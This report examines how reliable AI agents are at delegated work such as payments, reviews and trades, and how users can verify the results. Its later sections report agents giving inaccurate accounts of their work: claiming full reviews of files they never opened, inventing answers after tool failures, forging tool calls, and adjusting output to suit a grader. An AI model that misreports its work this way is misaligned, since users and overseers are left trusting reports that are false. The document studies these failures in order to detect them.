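Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer book, change or cancel flights. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a τ-bench task only if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent's replies contain the required information. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

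The researchers ran every task five times. Where the settings allowed, they had the model always choose the most likely token. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding and server load. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request, with typos and abbreviations, and the test software injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls. In another set of runs, the software renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the model being tested rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o reviewed the record for violations.

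Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

The claim that reliability "lags" depends partly on the scale. On the tracker, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves less room to improve. The distance from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 for the lowest agent to 0.13 for the highest. That is a smaller proportional improvement than in success rates, but it is clearly not a plateau.

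Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination, which matters more to a user who wants to send doubtful jobs to a person, improved less evenly. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings identified the tasks they had failed about as well as chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Newer models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o made these judgments, so they may contain errors. The pattern is plausible, though, because a customer-service agent has many chances to get an amount wrong.

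Nearly all models coped well with technical faults, but rewording a request lowered the success rate of several. The good result on faults may be partly due to the test's design. The fault injector interrupts 20% of calls, but according to the pseudocode in the appendix, it then retries up to three times by itself, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls. In that code, a failed call also never reaches the tool, so the test would miss the fault that matters most for payments, in which the money moves but the confirmation is lost and the agent pays again.

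### Later models and harder tests

The newest model in the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, and several generations of models have followed. No one seems to have run all twelve measures on these later models, but newer versions of τ-bench provide partial evidence about them.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer service at a bank. The agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents and sometimes learn from them which tools exist. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. The best agent, built on GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single attempt. Even when given the necessary documents, the best model passed only 39.7%, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty.

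In May, *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company that builds customer-service agents and created τ-bench, reported that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts, up from 25.5% and 9.3% for the best model when the benchmark launched. By early December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, but the site doesn't publish pass^k, the share of tasks passed on all k attempts.

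Capability clearly improved between the launch model and GPT-5.5, but whether consistency did depends on which version of the older agent one compares. Dividing pass^4 by the single-attempt rate estimates how likely an agent that has passed a task once is to pass it three more times. In Sierra's figures, this rises from 36% for the launch model to 55% for GPT-5.5. But Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with a different search tool, and it passed 24.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 13.4% on all four, which gives 54%.

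Bank-World is the most recent of these tests, and the models tested still made expensive mistakes with simple sums. In one task, the agent had to credit a merchant for two returns and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Each of the four models did this in at least five of its eight attempts. In another task, every agent distributed exactly $40,000 among three partners, but the individual shares were wrong in 15 of 32 attempts. In tasks without a simulated colleague, agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them.

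Rupawalla had GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, grade much of the work. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts, the two agreed on about 98% of full passes. Outsiders can't check the tasks, because Rupawalla keeps them private to prevent models from training on them.

Public tests have different problems. Sierra has incorporated corrections to the older τ-bench tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, still reports tasks that no agent can solve and a method of combining scores that inflates some models' results. The simulated customers are another weakness. Shi and colleagues found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained simulator errors that could have ruined the task. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but doesn't establish that real customers behave the same way. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

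A score also depends on the whole agent, not just its model, so a model's high score does not show how well a company's own agent built around it will perform. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) had AI models build customer-service agents. Their agents averaged between 48% and 73% in the airline, retail and telecom domains but 5.9% in banking, while agents built by experts passed 82.2% of tasks overall.

### When a $100 error counts the same as a $10 million error

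The safety formula has the same structure as the expected loss, but its severity weight is capped at 1.0, and the GPT-4o judge isn't instructed to consider how much money was involved. If two agents each commit one violation per 100 tasks, and both violations get the top weight, both agents score 0.99. If one agent's violation costs $100 and the other's costs $10 million, their expected losses per task are $1 and $100,000.

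The weights are compressed at the lower end too. Four low-severity violations, each in its own task, count as much as one deleted database. This is defensible in a general comparison of models, because nobody can know in advance what a wrong refund will cost each company that might use one. But someone deciding whether to delegate a particular job knows roughly what is at stake and should use their own estimates of the loss.

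### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that makes no serious mistake in testing may still make one later. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

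Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs. An agent that made no serious error in any of them could still have a failure rate as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, the expected loss on an unrecoverable $5,000 wire would be $115. Grok had no approval failures in 67 Bank-World attempts, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 4.5%.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the results of five runs of one task are more alike than the results of five different tasks. If every run of a task had the same result, the 130 runs would count as only 26 independent runs, and the bound would be about 11%.

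A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in 10,000. Testing alone is impractical for ruling out very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also regulate how engineers design and verify the software. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a hard limit in the payment service.

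### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Two equally accurate models can behave very differently if they are less than perfect. When a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its owner can fix the failures or avoid those tasks, but neither is possible if it fails on a different set each time. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, in response to the possible objection that reliability is just capability under another name. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be consistent and could safely be confident, but consider this irrelevant now because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

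The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. On the Princeton tracker, the four most reliable agents are also the four most accurate. High accuracy also guarantees high outcome consistency. An agent with an average success rate of 99% must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or 0.96. As models approach that success rate on a given job, measuring consistency separately will add little.

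But no such arithmetic limits how much harm the remaining failures can do. The case for separate measurement is therefore weakest for consistency and strongest for severity, which the Princeton method measures most crudely.

### A test plan

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, and that they demand more from agents that act without review. They don't say what the levels should be. For a firm that wants an agent to pay its suppliers, a workable plan might look like this:

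1. **Test the agent the firm will actually use**, with its real tools and permissions connected to a copy of the accounts. The firm should build tasks from its own past invoices, including some the agent ought to refuse, and keep them private. Agents in the GAIA tests could find answers online until the Princeton team blocked the sites, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. During development of Bank-World, a Gemini model split one credit into two because it assumed the grader wanted to see two.
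2. **Run every task at least eight times** and calculate pass^k for each type of job. A type that always fails can stay with an employee. A type that sometimes fails needs investigation before anyone delegates it.
3. **Reword each request** the way employees really write, with abbreviations and missing details. The payment should stay the same, unless the missing detail is one that the agent ought to ask about.
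4. **Break the tools on purpose.** Some faults should occur before the payment goes out and others after, with the confirmation missing, to see whether the agent pays twice.
5. **Set a separate limit for each severe action**, such as paying the wrong account or paying without approval. One occurrence fails the agent, however good its average, and after a fix the count starts again from zero.

The firm can calculate how many clean runs to require for the last step from the loss it is willing to accept. If a severe failure costs L and the firm accepts an expected loss of at most ℓ per payment, the failure rate must be no higher than ℓ/L, so by the rule of three the firm needs about 3L/ℓ clean runs. For payments of $5,000 and an acceptable loss of $5 per payment, that is 3,000 runs. Capping the agent's payments at $500 reduces the number to 300.

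Most of these runs should use different invoices, since repeating the same few invoices thousands of times would reveal little about how the agent handles others. Some runs can come from real work. While an employee still approves every payment, each proposal the employee properly checks counts as a run. A firm that pays 300 suppliers a month could collect enough runs for the $500 limit in its first month.

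## Checking that the work was done

Testing estimates how often an agent will fail over many jobs. After each real job, the user still has to check whether the agent finished it.

AI agents often fail to complete long jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which serves a finished model to its users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours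 required at least one human intervention.

These figures describe research at an AI company, so they don't predict how often an agent will complete a tax return or a refund. They also don't show what happened to the other 54%. An unfinished task can leave a useful draft with a list of gaps or a report that confidently describes work the agent never did.

### Forms of non-delivery

| Form | Example | What the user knows |
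|---|---|---|
| Nothing produced | The agent reaches its time limit without any output | The job isn't done |
| Partial work | The agent matches 280 of 312 bank transactions | Depends on whether the agent lists the gap |
| Late work | The summary arrives after the meeting it was for | The job is late |
| Justified refusal | The agent declines to book a slot that is already taken | The job isn't done, and why |
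| Impossible job attempted anyway | The agent tries to pay an invoice without a payment tool | Nothing, until the agent stops |
| Missing work reported as complete | The agent opens one file of 240 and reports reading them all | The user wrongly believes the job is done |

Partial or late work may still have value. If the agent lists the 32 transactions it did not match, an employee can finish the job in an hour. A code review that arrives a day late is usually still useful, but a late tax filing can bring a penalty.

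A refusal counts as non-delivery, but it may be the best outcome available. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes four cases of an agent correctly refusing to book an occupied slot or to cancel an event that didn't exist. Human graders marked all four wrong because the description they graded against was written as if the action had happened. A user can avoid the same mistake by stating in the terms when the agent may decline.

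Agents often fail to recognize that a job is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used. They told agents to judge whether each of the 1,036 altered tasks was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 attempted 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst of nine models, attempted 73.9%. In the paper's example of a payment job without a payment tool, carrying on used more than ten times as much computation as stopping at once. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample were impossible, so a few of the attempts may have been reasonable. In a real deployment, whoever left out the tool would be responsible for making the job impossible, but the agent would still be responsible for the time and money it wasted by trying.

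### Why a false report is worse than an admitted failure

If an agent reports that it failed, the user can try again, do the work themselves or hire someone else while there is still time. A false report of success removes the user's reason to check, so the missing work goes unnoticed until something depends on it. It can also trigger the next step automatically, such as paying the agent's fee where payment depends on completion.

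The value of a completion message depends on how often the agent also sends one after failing. Let p be the share of jobs that the agent completes, and m the share of its unfinished jobs that it reports as complete. If it reports every finished job correctly, the chance that a job reported as complete is really unfinished is

(1 − p) × m / (p + (1 − p) × m)

If an agent completes 95% of its jobs and reports 80% of its failures as complete, a job it reports as complete has about a 4% chance of not having been done. The chance was 5% before the report, so the report gives the user almost no information. If the agent misreported only 5% of its failures, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. Honest failure reports can therefore help a user more than a slightly higher success rate.

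### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures false completion reports with a test called OverclaimBench. The test has five file-review jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job has 100 to 519 files that count toward the score, and the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

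They tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and each ran in its maker's command-line software. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews because of its security safeguards, which left 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model could take in a whole collection at once, so those agents didn't skip files for lack of room.

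A file counted as *touched* if a tool's output showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Opening or searching the file could meet this standard, but listing its name could not. Lines read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, also counted. The standard is lenient, since one line of a 500-line file is enough. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

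| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Files untouched, gap disclosed | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Files untouched, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Files untouched, full review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading, meaning it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The instructions had asked each agent to explain the scope of its review, so not mentioning the gap also violated the instructions.

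In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other false claims were harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. In this test, a claim of full review was very weak evidence that the model had read everything. Even if all 366 complete runs had ended with such a claim, 409 of the 775 claims, or 53%, would have been false.

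The 67.9% figure is weaker evidence of non-delivery than it looks, because each job ended in a one-page brief and a competent reviewer might well search a large collection selectively instead of opening everything. Selective searching does not excuse the false claims, since an agent that worked this way could have said so. Claude Opus 5 did in one run, stating that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that 113 unread ones were the main gap.

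Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread material is the obvious explanation, rather than the claim itself, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed that they hadn't read everything missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. But their users knew that the review was incomplete.

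A program counted the touched files, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the report from each incomplete run as disclosing the gap, omitting it or claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues repeated the classification eight times for each of the 774 incomplete runs, and the verdict was the same every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that the verdicts are repeatable but not that they are correct, and the researchers report no comparison with human judges. Claude Opus 4.8 is also from the same family as three of the models tested. When the verdicts varied, it was mostly between omission and false claim. Both count as misleading, so the 80.4% total for misleading reports is more reliable than the split between the two categories.

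The jobs were also deliberately demanding. The researchers developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to large, tedious reviews. They also come from earlier models than those in Bank-World.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues used six of the models in 600 runs with subagents and 600 without. Requiring agents to delegate the reading to subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers stress that increase, but the overall rate of misleading reports matters more to a user, and it fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

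The agents were at fault in these runs, since the files were available, the tools worked and nobody asked them to hide anything. Smyth and colleagues suspect training is the underlying cause, because a grader who sees only the final report will reward a convincing one. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

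### Failures that start in the tool or the test harness

False reports are also common in ordinary software work, where nobody has designed the job to provoke them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions on public software projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Not every such claim concerns delivery, since an agent can create the right files and then miscount them. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after developers challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

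In one of these cases, an agent merged a change, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to a branch that the requested pull request didn't use, so the change never reached the pull request. The agent wrongly treated the passing tests and the upload as proof of delivery. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. All the developers had chosen to publish their session logs, so companies with private code may see different rates.

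In other cases the failure starts with a tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, 688 questions that only a tool could answer. The tool never returned a usable value. When it returned an error status, the agent reported the failure honestly every time under the main set of instructions. When the tool returned "ok" with unusable content, the agent answered dishonestly in 18.8% of cases on average, and in 45.3% when the content was a redaction label. Dishonest answers included invented values, unusable content passed on as real, and false excuses, such as claiming to have no access to account balances.

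Here the tool failed to deliver but returned a success status, and the agent then gave a false answer. Whoever runs the tool can fix the first problem by making it return an error whenever the result is empty or unreadable. To address the second, Sethi and colleagues instructed agents to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before answering, which reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% across all types of failure. A larger Gemini model graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against one person's labels on only 30 of them.

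A website can mislead an agent in the same way. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built copies of seven consumer websites and introduced faults that a competent user could notice and work around. In one group of tests, the site confirmed a change without saving it. Six agents that read pages as text failed 70% of these 504 runs, though they would have failed some on a working site too. In a typical run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status.

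The website caused the missing change, and the agent didn't notice it because it didn't reload the page. Across all fault types, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. The faults lowered people's success rate by 10 percentage points on a first attempt, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the six agents. Yin and colleagues modeled the faults on real ones but did not measure how often real sites produce them.

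The test harness, the software that runs the agent during a test, can also be the reason a tool call is never executed. Gurram's harness allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool call was executed, and many of the answers contained results the model expected instead of real ones. Both the model and the harness contributed to the failure, since the model answered before it had any data and the harness accepted the answer. One open-weight model called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% through its native interface. Gurram tested older models, but a company that writes its own agent software could make the same mistake with a new one.

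### Comparing the end state with the agreed terms

As in τ-bench, Yin and colleagues scored each run by the final state of the database, not by what the agent reported. They listed the changes the agent had to make and the data it had to leave alone. If the task is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read, the database must contain exactly five changes. Four changes would be partial work, and altering a sixth message as well as the five would be misexecution.

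A user can apply the same method to any job that leaves a record. The terms need to be specific enough to compare with that record, and someone should write them before the agent starts, because it is tempting to accept whatever arrives. The terms can also be wrong. Gurram found that the stored list of correct steps contradicted the request in 360 of 945 benchmark tasks. The comparison has to use data from the bank, the code repository or the customer database, not from a file the agent prepared. Some actions, such as pending payments, need to be checked again later.

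When the end state is hard to check directly, the user can require evidence for each claim. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this requirement changes what agents report. The study used 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people graded all 3,600 responses.

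| Instructions | False reports of success | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Differences in the requests probably explain why the 22.8% seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that agents report visible failures honestly. In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, false success was close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. It reached 85% when the user demanded that the agent choose between fixed answers, and was also high when the user asked it to conceal the failure. A company that requires its agent to answer "paid" or "not paid" should therefore add "unknown" as a third option.

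The drop to 0.8% is large and appeared in all six models, but every task was blocked, so an agent that always reported failure would have made no false claims of success. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the format also leads agents to report failure after they succeed. The tasks were synthetic and mostly had one step, and the graders could often recognize the format. Still, the four fields take almost no effort to add.

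Evidence must also match the claim it supports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a genuine health check of the previous version. They recommend that agents state, for each claim, the exact version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. Agents should not be able to tamper with the records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found clear signs of forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts from one incident.

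A reviewer can use the agent's own report to find the work, but the report should play no part in the decision to accept it. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A program that looked for expected words in the answer passed 63.4% of them, while one that checked the tool calls, the resulting changes and the reported values passed 5.6%. The first program wrongly passed runs because an answer about the weather in Mumbai, for example, contains the word "Mumbai" whether or not the agent looked anything up.

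### An acceptance check for a monthly reconciliation

To reconcile a bank account, a company matches its ledger to the bank's statement and explains every difference. Suppose a shop delegates this job for November. The statement has 312 lines and closes at $48,200, while the ledger shows $47,150.

Under the agreed terms, the agent must match every line of the statement to a ledger entry or list it as an exception by December 5. It must also document every ledger entry that has no line on the statement. It may add entries for bank charges and returned customer payments, but it may not change any other entry or move money. On December 4, the agent reports that it has reconciled all 312 lines and that the balances agree. The shop then checks the work as follows:

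1. **Get fresh data.** After the agent has stopped, an employee downloads the statement from the bank and the ledger from the accounting system.
2. **Recalculate the balances.** The ledger includes $1,300 in deposits that the bank hasn't yet credited and $2,450 in checks that nobody has cashed, so the adjusted bank balance is $48,200 + $1,300 − $2,450 = $47,050. The agent has added a $40 bank charge and a $60 returned payment to the ledger, which brings it to $47,150 − $100 = $47,050. The balances agree.
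3. **Count the lines.** Each of the 312 lines must appear exactly once in the agent's list. A script finds only 310. The missing lines are a $500 deposit and a $500 withdrawal, neither of which is in the ledger. They cancel out, so the balances agree without them.
4. **Check the unmatched entries.** The employee looks for the $1,300 in deposits on the early December statement and for the uncashed checks in the checkbook. Otherwise, an agent could make the balances agree by inventing a deposit.
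5. **Compare the ledger before and after.** A script confirms that the two permitted entries are the only changes.
6. **Sample the matches.** A line matched to the wrong entry would pass every earlier step, so the employee examines 30 matches chosen at random. If all are right, the rule of three still allows an error rate of about 10%, so the employee also checks every match above $5,000.

The job fails at the third step because it is partial work reported as complete. The shop should return it, even for two lines in 312, because the withdrawal could be a payment nobody authorized and the time to dispute it may be running out. Scripts can do most of this check every month at little cost, and only the fourth and sixth steps need much of a person's time.

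### Who can check work with no clear end state

The reconciliation is easy to check because the bank keeps its own record. No such record exists for a security review, a market analysis or a legal memo, so nobody can look up whether, for example, a security review found every flaw.

Parts of such work still leave traces. A script can list the files an agent opened, and a junior employee can confirm that each source in a memo exists and contains the quoted passage. Yang and colleagues suggest asking which required outcomes the agent has established, whether the evidence belongs to the version in question, and what supports each explanation. A firm can also use OverclaimBench's method of planting a few known errors in a copy of the material. An agent that misses three out of four planted errors has probably missed real ones too. Finding all four is weaker evidence that the work was thorough,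 because the real errors may be of another kind.

A second model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. That makes it useful for deciding where to look, but it would miss about one bad claim in eight. It also tests only whether the report matches the work, so it would not detect a poor analysis that was reported accurately.

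A second model also may not check the text as written. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it first restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change.

Human reviewers need both expertise and access to the records. Gurram's three graders agreed on 91 of 100 runs, but they had only a description of each task to grade against. Their majority verdict differed from the checking program's in 18 cases. The data from the tools supported the program in 16 cases and the graders in none, with two unclear. Agreement among reviewers is therefore poor evidence that they are right if none of them has seen what the agent did.

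The person who delegates a legal memo often can't judge it, which may be why they delegated it. They then have to pay someone who can, and this limits what is worth delegating. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and a check takes c hours and always catches a failure. If failed work is worthless and the person has to start again, the expected time with the agent is c + (1 − p) × T, which is less than T only if

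c < p × T

For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, the check must take less than about 83 minutes. That is plenty of time to run a set of tests or check a reconciliation. It is probably too little for a security review if the only way to find what the agent missed is to redo the review. The agent may still be useful there as an extra reader, provided the firm relies on the person's review.

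## Executing trades and payments

For trades and payments, the most useful checks come before the action. A shop that finds two lines missing from a reconciliation can send the work back before relying on it, but it can rarely do this with a payment, because the money moves when the tool call runs. Checking the end state afterwards may help the user recover the money, but it can't prevent the error.

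### Forms of misexecution

| Form | Example | How the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong asset | The agent buys shares in a company with a similar name | The account shows an unfamiliar holding |
| Wrong amount | It sends $5,000 instead of $500 | The balance is too low |
| Wrong account | It pays a supplier's old bank account | The supplier complains, since the user's own balance looks right |
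| Wrong price | It sells at once, below the user's minimum | The trade confirmation shows the price |
| Wrong time | It buys after an earnings announcement instead of before | The record shows the time |
| Duplicate | It pays the same invoice twice | The statement has two entries |

Few losses caused by trading agents have been well documented so far. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports one of the larger ones, in which an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A fixed cap on tips would have stopped that transfer.

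### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software without a language model can make the same kinds of mistake. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept repeating orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

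The program was an order router, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the smaller orders once they added up to the full order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

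In July 2012, Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the program opened on August 1, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because nothing was counting them.

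The router turned 212 small customer orders from retail investors into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $2 million per original order.

The eighth server made the same error on every order that carried the setting, so the failure was deterministic. Tests on the other seven servers would not have revealed it.

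Knight also had chances to stop the losses. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff left the router running while they looked for the fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. An agent's owner could easily make a similar mistake by reverting the agent to an older version before stopping it.

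### Limits that apply before the trade

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their controls must be reasonably designed to do the following before an order reaches the market:

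- Block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Block orders whose price or size is outside set limits, whether one at a time or over a short period.
- Block orders that appear to be duplicates.
- Ensure that orders comply with other regulatory requirements.

The firm must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule doesn't specify limits, so each firm has to choose ones that suit its business.

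Knight had several controls, but they were in the wrong places. Some checked orders before they reached the router, so they couldn't catch errors the router made. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

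When an agent makes a payment, a check on the user's instructions or the model's plan comes too early to catch a wrong number in the final tool call. The software that submits the payment should do the last check, comparing the payment with what the user approved.

The market access rule doesn't depend on what generates an order, so it should also cover orders that an AI agent sends through a US broker. Its purpose is to protect the broker, other traders and the financial system, so it would give the agent's user only limited protection. If an agent put a customer's entire $50,000 into the wrong company's shares, the order would probably pass every check, because the customer has the money and the order's size and price are ordinary.

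The rule also covers only securities, so much cryptocurrency trading falls outside it. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a user's account. Agent OS has no built-in loss limit, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Users can set their own limits by confining the agent to a subaccount.

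### Execution fidelity

A limit on size or price stops extreme errors but lets through a wrong payment of ordinary size. In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026), Zhaoming Yin of Datumpont AI tries to prove a stronger guarantee. Yin built an agent that moves cryptocurrency on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose entries nobody can edit. By August 2026, the agent had carried out 108 real operations.

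Yin concedes that no software can reliably decide whether a transaction matches what a user meant by a request in ordinary language. But software can require the agent to commit to one exact transaction, show it to the user as a preview, and then carry out only that transaction.

The preview shows the amount and, for both the source and the destination, the wallet, blockchain, address and protocol (the token or type of account that holds the value), so a person can check it quickly. For example, if a user asks to "deposit all my USDC to Hyperliquid", where USDC is a token designed to be worth a dollar and Hyperliquid is an exchange, the preview would show 54.33 USDC leaving an address on the Arbitrum blockchain and becoming a trading balance at the user's address on Hyperliquid, with the wallet unchanged. A request such as "move my stables somewhere safer" doesn't determine these details,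 so the agent can't preview a transaction and should ask what the user means.

A *session* σ is one request, the one transaction τₚ that the agent previews for it, and whatever follows. If real(σ) is the collection of transactions that actually take effect, the session has *execution fidelity* when

real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τₚ}}

Execution fidelity requires that either no transaction occurs or only the previewed transaction τₚ occurs, exactly once. The collection counts repeats, so two copies of τₚ violate the condition. An agent that never pays anyone satisfies it, so execution fidelity limits misexecution but does not protect against non-delivery.

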